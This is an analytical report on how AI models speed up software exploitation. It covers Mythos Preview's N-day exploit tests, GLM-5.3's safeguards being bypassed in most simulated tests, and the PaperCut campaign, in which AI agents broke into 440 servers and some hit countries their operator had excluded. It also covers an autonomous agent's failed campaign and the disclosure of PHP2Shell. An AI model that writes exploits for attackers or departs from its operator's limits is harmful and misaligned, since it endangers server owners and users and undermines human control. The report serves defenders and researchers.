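In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly Anthropic's models could do this. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public.) They gave the models 18 recent fixes for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and allowed three attempts at each.

| Mythos Preview | Firefox | Windows |
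|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Flaws it could fully exploit | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour and the slowest of the eight about 12 hours. These times are for the fastest attempt at each flaw, so an attacker would need to run many attempts in parallel to match them. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. With its safeguards switched off, Opus 4.8, the best publicly available model in the test, exploited two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones. By comparison, attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 study by Mandiant.

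Firefox and Windows both get updates quickly. The Firefox fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before the version containing them came out. Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically offers an update to 90% of computers within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the model would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any computer on that schedule received the update.

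The tests are weaker evidence about exposed servers. The Firefox tests covered only the part of the browser that runs websites' code, without the protections around it. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the computer. An internet-wide scan would not detect either kind of flaw. The models also had a prepared test system and did not have to find targets or avoid detection. The PaperCut campaign, in which AI agents broke into 440 servers in August and September 2026, is better evidence on those steps. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells, although a program checked each exploit by running it on both the patched and the unpatched version of Firefox, or on a fresh copy of Windows.

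When owners patch servers slowly, the low price probably matters more than the speed, because attacking a few days earlier adds few targets. If the $15,700 includes the failed attempts, the Windows test cost about $750 for each flaw tried. At that price, trying all 10,740 flaws disclosed in August 2026 would cost about $8 million, which a government could easily afford. A criminal group could try 300 well-chosen ones for $225,000. Attackers are known to use only a tiny share of new flaws, which leaves many others to try.

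When exploits take little effort to build, owners may also find it harder to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely, based on what human attackers would find worth the effort. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited at least one in Microsoft's lowest category.

### How large the jump was

Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen sets of security tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

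Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

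The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Since curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, this result is weak evidence about ordinary software, which has far more flaws left to find.

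If Epoch AI is right, restricting Mythos Preview kept attackers from using its exploit-writing ability for a while but did much less to stop them finding flaws. The model also raised fewer false alarms, which is a big advantage when human review is the bottleneck. The outside firms checked 6,376 candidates to confirm 6,009 flaws. If only half of the candidates had been real, they would have had to check about 12,000 to confirm as many.

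### Is a lead of six months enough?

The restriction could work only until somebody released a similar model without such limits. In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that this was already close. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, outside its maker's control. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the download by two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards.

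Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in one of Anthropic's comparisons, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2, as roughly level with Opus 4.6.

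On that comparison, open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months. Broader measures give similar or slightly longer lags. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months.

Whether that is long enough depends on how soon a patch comes out and how quickly owners install it. Suppose defenders find a flaw with a restricted model, and an open-weight model that can find and exploit the same flaw comes out 195 days (about six and a half months) later. The table assumes a constant half-life, with 87 days again representing slow patching.

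| Time from discovery to patch | Still vulnerable after 195 days, 30-day half-life | Still vulnerable after 195 days, 87-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 1% | 21% |
| 14 days | 2% | 24% |
| 90 days | 9% | 43% |
| No patch yet | 100% | 100% |

A six-month lead is therefore enough for a flaw that the maker fixes within two weeks and most owners patch within a month or two, but not for slowly patched servers. It does not help with most of the flaws Anthropic has reported, which still have no known fix. A twelve-month lead would bring the 43% down to 9%, but would hardly change the number of hosts whose owners never patch. The lead also starts again with each stronger model, which will find flaws that earlier models missed.

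The lead has already largely gone for flaws with a published fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Anyone who used one of these versions to visit the attacker's web page would have exposed the files on their computer.

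The $1,000 excludes most of the work. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including early trials and a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and failed to break into it. The published fix was also not enough for the attacks on the newest Firefox versions, which depended on a second, unpublished flaw that Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The model did combine the two flaws itself.

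Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had seen little public evidence of serious attacks with GLM-5.3 by 6 October. That was only about five weeks after the model became available for download, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Still, Lambert's observation suggests that cheap exploits had not immediately led to a wave of major attacks traced to the model.

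### When a rumour is enough

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, observed that a rumour of a flaw had been enough for his AI agents to find it. This is one person's experience and gives no success rate, but a rumour clearly makes the search much smaller. Suppose an agent can search one software component for $500. An attacker would pay $500,000 to search 1,000 components for a flaw, but only $500 if a rumour named the component that had it.

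This is a problem for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder, the maker and sometimes the distributors keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. A rumour used to be of little use without an expert to spend weeks following it up. Now an attacker might learn where to point an agent from an unusual meeting, a hurried release or a vague warning to customers. Telling distributors early lets them prepare their own updates, but it also means more people could accidentally reveal something. The secret itself can also leak, as it did with PHP2Shell in October 2026.

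Others may also find the flaw without any hint, as happened with Heartbleed. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that someone else finds a given flaw. It then has a 73% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If AI raises the monthly chance to 40%, that falls to 22%. Cutting the wait to two weeks would raise it to 79%. The monthly rates are invented, but they show why a 90-day wait that was reasonable for human researchers may now be too long.

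Shorter deadlines are hard on the people who write the fixes. Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic they were already badly overstretched, partly because other people were sending them many poor AI-written reports, and some asked it to slow down. By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports. The developer jyn, writing after the release of a cheaper version of GLM-5.3, was more optimistic about writing fixes with AI's help and thought deploying them would be the hard part.

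A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists three of Madhavapeddy's proposals: developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously, and blocking attacks with filtering rules until owners have patched. Ament and colleagues likewise advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Private fixes would have prevented much of what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox, but they get less of the outside review and testing that open-source projects work in public to obtain. Secrecy also protects users only until the release, when anyone can compare the new version with the old one.

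Releasing software continuously shortens the wait between writing a fix and shipping it. Mozilla has gone from monthly to roughly weekly updates for Firefox, which install when the user restarts the browser. Servers are harder to keep updated, because administrators worry that updates will break other software, and more frequent updates give them more to test.

Filtering rules avoid that worry and can take effect within hours across a large network. Pauley and colleagues' data suggest that these rules could stop most attack traffic if operators installed them automatically. But they don't protect servers outside such networks, and a rule that others can read or test may hint at the flaw as much as a rumour would.

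## PaperCut, August and September 2026: AI agents break into 440 servers

PaperCut is a program that schools, companies and public bodies use to control and charge for printing. Most PaperCut servers only need to be reachable from inside the owner's network, but some owners open them to the internet, for example so that staff can manage them remotely. In late August 2026, attackers began combining two flaws in the program that together let anyone who could connect to a server run code on it.

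GreyNoise (2026), a company that studies attackers through a network of decoy systems, traced one campaign to an operator who probably speaks Russian. The operator used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries in less than two days. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the contents of a folder of working files that the operator left open to the internet. SC Media (2026) reports that GreyNoise and Blackpoint observed the same campaign.

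### From the first report to the last break-in

This timeline combines GreyNoise's times with those in PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), converted from Australian time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 27 August, 16:10 | First emergency patch, for versions 25 and 26 |
| 28 August, 10:42 | Second emergency patch, extended to version 24 about 90 minutes later |
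| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:22 | Third emergency patch |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign starts |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, for a total of at least 440 |
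| 10 September, 04:00 | Fully tested releases replace the emergency patches |

Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attack on a customer on 26 August, so the flaws were zero-days. But the AI campaign came later, and every supported version had a patch by the time the attacker created the workspace. The attacker first broke in just under four hours after creating it.

Other attackers were already active. watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* reports over 1,000 attempts to exploit the flaws on its decoy servers. On 31 August, about 11 hours before the AI campaign's workspace was created, an attacker got into one decoy on the second try, 52 minutes after the first failed. Somebody then explored the server by hand, pausing to read the results of each command.

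The most quoted figure from the AI campaign is that it compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. At that pace, 440 servers would have taken about 17 minutes, but the campaign took more than 31 hours. It reached 78 organisations in the first hour and then averaged roughly a dozen servers an hour. The easiest targets fell quickly at the start. The slower pace afterwards includes retries, repairs to the attack software and newly found targets.

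Even at the slower pace, the last recorded break-in came nine days before the first official deadline. CISA had given US federal agencies until 11 September to deal with the first flaw and until 14 September to deal with the second, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Candidates and victims

The attacker's target lists kept changing, so the campaign's success rate depends on which list is used.

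| List | Targets | 440 as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly vulnerable targets in an early scan, 31 August | 462 | 95% |
| Targets in the first full run, 1 September | 517 | 85% |
| Addresses sorted by country, 31 August | 1,005 | 44% |
| Broadest list in the attacker's files | 4,107 | 11% |

None of these percentages is a real success rate, which would require a fixed list of vulnerable servers and a record of what happened to each one. The attacker improved the scanning tool after the early scan and was still adding targets on 2 September, so some victims may not have been on the shorter lists. The broadest list probably included many addresses with no working PaperCut server, since it had about four times as many entries as there were exposed servers, by independent estimates.

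The files also include a summary of 291 failures, dated 1 September.

| What went wrong | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack reached its last step, but the expected result never came back | 161 |
| The attacker's code ran but could not create an administrator account | 60 |
| The server did not accept an earlier step | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

If these failures all came from the run with 517 targets, the attack succeeded on 226 of them, or 44%. That is close to GreyNoise's count of more than 223 compromised servers by the end of the day. But the attacker's code had also run on 60 of the "failed" servers, which counts as a compromise by the usual definition. The attacker evidently used a stricter one. Including these 60 servers would raise the total to 286 and the success rate to 55%.

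### After the first server

Breaking into a PaperCut server gave the attacker control of one machine. Taking over the rest of the victim's network required further steps, which the attacker had not completed against most victims when GreyNoise last observed the campaign.

| Stage | Victims | Share of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Server compromised | 440 | 100% |
| Credentials taken | 280 | 64% |
| Secrets of the operating system or the wider Windows network taken | 147 | 33% |
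| Full control of the Windows network | 12 | 3% |

The 440 servers belonged to 395 organisations that GreyNoise identified and some victims that it could not. Education accounted for 204 of the servers and for seven of the 12 networks the attacker fully controlled. GreyNoise thinks this reflects who buys PaperCut more than any interest the attacker had in schools.

The count of 12 may be slightly too low. GreyNoise's timeline records the attacker gaining full control at the first victim, in Australia, but its table by country shows no such case there. GreyNoise may instead have listed the organisation under another country.

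The two companies' accounts suggest different reasons for the drop from 440 to 12. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days to the attacker not following up on every victim immediately. When the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. If GreyNoise is right, the attacker could have taken control of many more networks by going back to them.

Blackpoint Cyber's findings suggest that the attacker met more resistance. On 3 September the attacker's files listed 398 targets for further work on their Windows networks, with 367 marked as failed or incomplete. Security software on some machines had blocked the attacker's tools, and the agents had changed their methods in response. Both explanations are probably partly right. The 3% was measured while the work was unfinished, so it doesn't show that the other 97% of the networks could have resisted.

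On 1 September, a filtering rule in Cloudflare's web firewall blocked an attack before it reached the server. Filtering can therefore work against such a campaign, but GreyNoise doesn't report how many other servers had similar protection, so it is unclear how often it did.

### How many servers were exposed

Field Effect's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Chained in Active Attacks* (2026) reported about 1,000 exposed PaperCut servers on 31 August but did not name the scan behind the figure. That is close to the attacker's 1,005 candidate addresses. Dataconomy, writing about a different PaperCut flaw, reported an earlier Shadowserver count of just over 1,100.

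Shadowserver also counted 204 servers that were still vulnerable on 31 August, about 60 of them in the United States, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Over the next two days, the AI campaign broke into more than twice as many servers worldwide, including 98 in the United States. Shadowserver must therefore have missed many vulnerable servers, unless it was measuring something narrower.

A scan can greatly underestimate the number of vulnerable servers. A scan that avoids doing harm may be unable to confirm the flaw on some configurations, and it may miss servers on unusual ports. If the test covered only the original form of the attack, it would also have classed servers with the first, incomplete patch as safe. No published account establishes which of these explanations applies here.

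The break-ins give a better minimum for the number of vulnerable servers, because any server that ran the attacker's code must have been vulnerable. If about 1,000 servers were exposed, the 440 break-ins mean that at least 44% were still vulnerable four to six days after the first patch.

That is slower than the popular websites with Heartbleed, half of which were patched within about two days. With a two-day half-life, only about 20% of the original PaperCut servers would still have been vulnerable when the full campaign began. For 440 to remain, there would have had to be about 2,200 originally, twice Shadowserver's earlier count.

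No public survival curve exists for the following weeks. PaperCut wrote on 10 September that most customers had a server that was patched or behind a firewall, and that reports of new break-ins had slowed considerably. But "most customers" includes the many whose servers were never exposed. Attackers were still targeting the servers that remained open.

PaperCut released no fix for version 23 or older, which 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations Huntress tracked were running. Those owners had to upgrade or restrict access to the server. If the 1,000 exposed servers had the same mix of versions, about 470 of them would have had no patch available, though the public accounts don't show how many of the victims were running those versions. The simplest protection, available to every owner, was to take the server off the internet. Doing so on the day of the advisory would have protected it about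 four days before this campaign began.

### Patched servers that were still open

The first emergency patch did not fully close the flaws. Researchers at Huntress and watchTowr found ways around it, and watchTowr did so the day after the advisory. PaperCut released the second patch about 18.5 hours after the first. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026) lists every build before the second patch as affected.

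The owners who had patched fastest therefore had to patch again. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported the replacement patch on 28 August, but an owner who had installed the first patch and stopped following the news would have thought the server was safe. It is unknown how many of the 440 victims had done this.

How much protection the second patch gave is less clear. A Huntress researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that it withstood Huntress's own exploit. But according to PaperCut's notes, the third patch blocked further forms of attack that the company had seen in use. The third patch came out about eight minutes before the full AI campaign started, so almost no victim could have installed it in time. In its final advice, PaperCut told owners with either of the first two patches to upgrade immediately, and said those with the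 third could wait for a convenient time.

PaperCut's *Behind the scenes* (2026), written by its chief executive, explains why the company released incomplete patches. After an earlier PaperCut flaw became widely known in 2023, much of the damage came from groups that joined in after the first attackers. This time the company wanted to give owners some protection before a second wave, so it skipped the manual tests it normally runs with real printers. As a result, an emergency patch broke some customers' logins and database connections.

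This was probably the right choice for most owners, because a patch that stopped the known attack on 27 August was better than none, as long as they also installed the next one. But each extra patch required another decision and interruption.

The emergency patches also made patching harder to measure from outside, because they kept the version number of the unpatched software. Even PaperCut's own warning inside the program could not detect whether a server had the fix. Until the tested releases came out on 10 September, a scan based on version numbers would have counted patched servers as vulnerable. A scan that tested only for the original attack could have wrongly counted servers with the first patch as safe. With either scan, starting the survival curve at a single patch date would be misleading.

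### The operator, the agents and the scripts

The campaign combined human decisions, AI work and ordinary automation. The operator gave the agents tasks, interrupted a long scan and set rules about which countries to avoid. On the first afternoon, according to GreyNoise's timeline, the software prompted the operator for permission to continue.

The agents researched the flaws, wrote and tested the attack software, and changed it when something went wrong. They kept notes on what they had finished, what was blocking them and what to try next, so a later session could continue without the operator explaining everything again. On 1 September they found and fixed a bug while the campaign was running.

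Ordinary scripts did much of the repetitive work. According to Blackpoint Cyber, the scripts could handle up to 200 targets at once and run up to 100 rounds of retries. They also checked which servers were reachable and removed finished targets. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the campaign was not fully autonomous, since nothing in the files shows an AI discovering the flaws, choosing hundreds of targets and breaking into them without a human.

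GreyNoise gives the agents a larger role, and Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, summarises GreyNoise's findings as agents doing most of the work on their own. The disagreement is partly about what "autonomous" means. The campaign was autonomous if that requires only that agents do most of the work without step-by-step direction, but not if it requires them to choose the goal or work without supervision. The count of "hundreds of AI agents" is also weak evidence of how many decisions the agents made, because a script can do most of the work at each target.

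The agents used Codex, OpenAI's program for letting a model write code and run commands, but with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of one of OpenAI's. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but GreyNoise does not say whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy or used DeepSeek's online service. The campaign did not depend on the strongest models, since the best open-weight models trail those by about half a year in cyber ability.

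The operator told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa, but GreyNoise's table shows 20 compromised servers in eight of them: nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. Markovic also names Russia, but the table lists no victim there.

GreyNoise treats this as agents deviating from their instructions but is uncertain why it happened. The filtering script may simply have put some servers in the wrong country, because it relied on a free database that guesses location from an internet address, and such databases make mistakes. The rules also changed during the campaign. A later note told the agents to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new lists, and those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers. Whatever the cause, the operator's restriction was unreliable,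 and about one victim in 22 was in a country the operator meant to exclude.

### An agent that broke into nothing

Unit 42 described another campaign from 2026, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets using both an autonomous agent and manual operations. This agent also used a DeepSeek model, and the attacker gave it instructions through Telegram.

| | Autonomous part | Manual part |
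|---|---|---|
| Products attacked | Two tools for building automated workflows | Four products, including Citrix remote-access systems |
| Confirmed results | No break-ins | Data taken from 3 organisations, commands run on 11 other systems |

Unit 42 recovered one session, from 7 May, and found no instructions to the agent after the initial task. The agent first looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84, but only one ran a vulnerable version, and that server lacked the settings the attack needed. The agent decided that Langflow was a poor target, compared ten other groups of products and switched to n8n, a workflow tool.

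The agent's search for n8n systems shows that an exposed system may not be exploitable. The agent found 25,209 exposed systems in China, sampled about 100, and checked the versions of roughly 40. Three were vulnerable, but the agent couldn't exploit them, because the attack required a feature to be open to people without a login, and on these systems it was not. The agent then scanned more than 50 others and found none with that feature open.

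Unit 42 thinks the agent only narrowly failed, since weaker settings would have let it in. It is also unclear how many targets the agent missed, because it checked only a small sample. If the 50 or so systems in the last scan were typical, up to about 1,500 of the 25,209 systems (6%) could still have been exploitable. A simple script would have been better suited to checking them all. Unit 42 thinks the agent probably sampled to save computing costs.

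The manual part's better results don't prove that the human was more capable, because the attacker used different flaws there. The attacker may also have had Codex's help developing exploits, though no conversation logs survived. Unit 42 also found signs of attacks on an unknown number of other systems, whose addresses were in a file the attacker had deleted.

Much of the difference from PaperCut comes from the flaws. A Huntress researcher called the PaperCut attack "point and shoot" because it needed only the server's address, not a password. The PaperCut operator also focused on one product, tested the attack in a private lab and used scripts to repeat it. Unit 42's agent moved between products with exploit code it had downloaded, and gave up on each one when the conditions weren't right for the exploit.

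Researchers know both campaigns in such detail because the attackers made mistakes. The agent Unit 42 described exposed its operator's files by starting a file server in the wrong folder, and the PaperCut attacker's files were also open to the internet. More careful attackers may have run other campaigns, with more or less success, and researchers would know much less about them.

### The same target list without AI

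A conventional script could have broken into many of the same servers. Once an exploit works, repeating it takes little time. On one of watchTowr's decoys, a different attacker completed the whole break-in in under five seconds. A program that handles 200 targets at once can therefore break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, whether or not AI wrote it.

Attackers have also exploited PaperCut without this kind of AI help. In 2023, ransomware gangs and an Iranian state-backed group used earlier flaws in the software, according to Greig. In 2026, human researchers at Huntress had a working exploit on the day of the advisory, four days before the attacker's workspace existed, and they had less public information to work from than the agents did. By the time of the campaign, a ready-made exploit module was public, and the agents switched to it when their own code proved unreliable.

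The agents probably made more difference after the first pass. They sorted failures by cause and changed the software, whereas an unrepaired script would have kept failing on the same servers. The counts allow a rough estimate of how much this added.

| Assumption about an unrepaired script | Servers it would reach | Left for the agents' repairs |
|---|---|---|
| It stops at the first hour's total | 78 | 362 (82%) |
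| It matches the first day's total | 223 | 217 (49%) |

The repairs' contribution could be below 49%, because some of the second day's victims were new targets, and a script can accept new targets and retry old ones without AI. The individual repairs that Blackpoint Cyber describes had modest effects. For example, changing how the software connected to servers let it finish its work on eight more targets. The agents also put some of their effort into correcting their own mistakes. They had accidentally removed an earlier fix, and one test reported success before a break-in had happened.

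A skilled programmer who watched the results and repaired the script could probably have reached hundreds of servers too, given the same list and a few days of work. Blackpoint Cyber likewise sees the main effect of AI as reducing human effort, not creating a new kind of attack. Nobody knows how many hours the operator spent, so the size of that reduction is unknown.

Reducing the work through agents could matter most for products with few exposed servers. PaperCut had only about 1,000, and many attackers might not spend a week of skilled work on a target that small. If agents cut the work to a day, the same person could attack several such products in a week. The number of victims for each product would still depend on how many owners had left their servers open.

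## PHP2Shell, October 2026: a flaw in most of the world's web servers

Seven weeks after the PaperCut campaign, server owners had to deal with flaws in PHP, which runs on millions of exposed systems, compared with about a thousand for PaperCut. PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular programs for running websites, depend on it. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) cites estimates that more than 70% of websites use PHP.

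On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, an attacker without a password could use them to run code on a server. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade and affected every version from 5.4.0 onwards. The wave of break-ins that many people expected did not come in the first weeks.

### A bug that nobody could exploit in 2024

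PHP's developers had known about part of the problem for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the security company Quarkslab audited PHP in 2024. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws. The developers thought an attacker might be able to exploit it but found no way to do so.

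Calif, the security firm that later built working attacks, says in *php2shell* that the bug stayed unfixed because nobody had proved it was exploitable. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, says PHP's security team developed several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or causing new problems. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Both accounts can be true, because without a working attack the team had less reason to accept the damage a fix might do.

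By the summer of 2026, several groups had searched PHP for flaws with AI, and the Foundation had helped scan it with Claude Mythos. Calif therefore didn't expect to find anything critical when it began its own audit on 30 July. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. Within days Calif had the beginnings of an attack on WordPress, and on 11 August it reported a way to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported another route on 24 August.

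*PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that, according to Wiz's researchers, AI made it much easier to turn the old bug into a working exploit. Human knowledge also helped. Calif credits its success to asking the right questions, based on a similar PHP flaw that its researcher Stefan Esser had found in 2004. Earlier AI searches without that lead had apparently not shown that the bug was exploitable.

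Two teams reported the flaw on the same day, after more than ten years without any reports, which suggests that others with similar tools could have found it too. This is weaker evidence than two reports from unconnected teams would be, because Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme and both teams may have used similar models. Other old bugs that developers judged impossible to exploit may also need a second look, since those judgements may hold only for the tools of the time.

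### The last days of secrecy

PHP's developers and the researchers kept the flaws secret for ten weeks while they prepared the patches. The Foundation says this worked well until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' CVE identifiers began circulating online. The developers then moved the release forward by a day. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) gives the release time, citing a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency. Amazon's observations below come from a statement reproduced in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and the other honeypot times come from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

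| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the problem |
| 17 October | Amazon's honeypots record an attempt to exploit it |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE identifiers begin circulating |
| 20 October, 21:57 | First attempt on OffSeq's honeypots |
| 21 October, 02:00–08:00 | Amazon records further attempts, apparently by several attackers |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the patches |
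| 21 October, 16:21 | A second type of attempt reaches OffSeq's honeypots |

The attempt on 17 October came three days before the identifiers leaked, so the leak can't explain it. Amazon thinks an attacker was responsible because the request came through a commercial anonymisation network, but it doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Somebody who already knew the secret could also have been testing an exploit. Amazon is unsure whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

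This uncertainty affects how PHP2Shell is counted in statistics on attackers' speed. If attempts count, the time-to-exploit is −4 days and the flaw was a zero-day. If only successful attacks count, the earliest detailed evidence is a honeypot report dated 24 October, three days after the patch. The flaw can therefore lower or raise the average time-to-exploit, depending on a counting rule that readers rarely see.

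### Shutdowns, filters and bulk updates

Many owners took their websites offline without waiting for a patch. Censys' *PHP2Shell* briefing describes government agencies across Europe doing this as a precaution, and Cross reports that the Dutch national cybersecurity centre took down its own site. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that these precautionary outages don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. Some news reports could have left the impression that attackers had caused them.

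A shutdown blocks every attack from the internet for as long as it lasts. An owner who acted as soon as the identifiers began circulating had to stay offline for just under 23 hours before a patch came out, which is less of a problem for a government information page than for an online shop. Most of the Dutch municipal staff whom Ethembabaoglu and colleagues interviewed could name only Log4j as a flaw that had led to a shutdown. PHP2Shell was therefore unusual, and organisations acted before they knew whether the attacks worked.

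There is less evidence that filtering helped. Before the patches came out, the developer Vincent Schmalbach suggested two temporary changes, one of which made a web server refuse a whole class of requests, but warned that they only lowered the risk. When somebody proposed relying on a similar measure, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that updating PHP was the only real protection.

Cloudflare's chief executive reported a huge rise in targeted attempts, according to *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026). That figure measures what attackers sent through Cloudflare's network. Estimating how many break-ins a filter prevented also requires knowing how many of those requests would have worked on the servers behind it. If almost none would have, the filter prevented very few break-ins, even if it blocked every request.

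Blocking the attackers' addresses was not a good alternative, because the early attempts came through anonymisation services, which many people share. *Reputation Radar #17* (2026) argues that the addresses' records justified an investigation but not a block.

Hosting companies probably protected far more websites. According to Whittaker, the secrecy was meant to give the companies with the most servers time to prepare before the public release. One of them, DreamHost, had announced by 22 October that its entire network was updated. Linux distributors, by contrast, had little or no warning before Heartbleed.

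An update by one hosting company can protect many sites. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* counted over 59 million WordPress sites on 1 million internet addresses in June 2026, an average of 59 per address. At that average, a company that updates 10,000 addresses protects 590,000 sites without their owners doing anything.

Owners who managed their own servers had more to do, and many may not have realised it. Cross reports that the security company Wordfence confirmed that updating WordPress does not fix PHP. A site that had installed every WordPress update automatically could still be vulnerable. For some servers, someone also had to package the patch before it could be installed. EconoTimes reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the packages after the release moved forward.

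### How Censys tracks the patching

Censys estimated that millions of services were at risk. Its *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* tracks them by the PHP version each one reports, with a total for every day since the release. It also counts upgrades, meaning services that once reported an affected version and later reported a fixed one. This count excludes services that disappeared, but it also misses patched replacements at new addresses.

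The daily total should be read with more caution, because many owners took their websites offline around the day of the release. The first days of the curve may therefore reflect disconnected servers as well as patched ones, and the total could rise again if sites came back unpatched.

The tracker also groups services by how far behind they are. PHP has several branches, such as 8.3 and 8.4, each with its own series of updates. The fixed version in the 8.3 branch is 8.3.36, so a server with 8.3.35 is one release behind. That server was up to date the day before the patch, and its owner will probably install the patch soon. A server six or more releases behind had already missed at least five updates, and its owner may well miss this one too. The size of this second group is a better guide to how many servers will stay unpatched than the speed of patching in the first week.

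Backports complicate this grouping. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) notes that a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still reports PHP 8.3.6, which makes it look 30 releases behind. Most of the Ubuntu servers that West and Moore studied had the same problem, so the tracker may overstate how many owners have ignored the patch.

Censys was not the only organisation to measure the exposure. VirusTotal (2026), a Google service that checks suspicious files, published its own sizing, and Lake (2026), in *Censys takes census of the Internet like no one else*, discusses why counts of PHP2Shell differ. Definitions alone can cause large differences. Suppose there are 1,000 PHP servers a week after the release:

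- 150 report a fixed version.
- 250 are on a supported branch and unpatched.
- 100 are on a supported branch and have a backport, but report an old version.
- 350 are on an unsupported branch, and 50 of them have a backport.
- 150 hide their version, and 50 of them have the patch.

| What the analyst counts | Servers |
|---|---|
| All servers running PHP | 1,000 |
| Affected or unknown version | 850 |
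| Affected version | 700 |
| Affected version on a supported branch | 350 |
| Actually vulnerable | 650 |

The numbers are invented, but each definition is reasonable. Depending on the definition, a headline about these servers could give 350 or 1,000, and neither would be the number that are vulnerable. Counting websites instead of servers would widen the gap much further, because one server can host hundreds of sites.

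### Versions without an official fix

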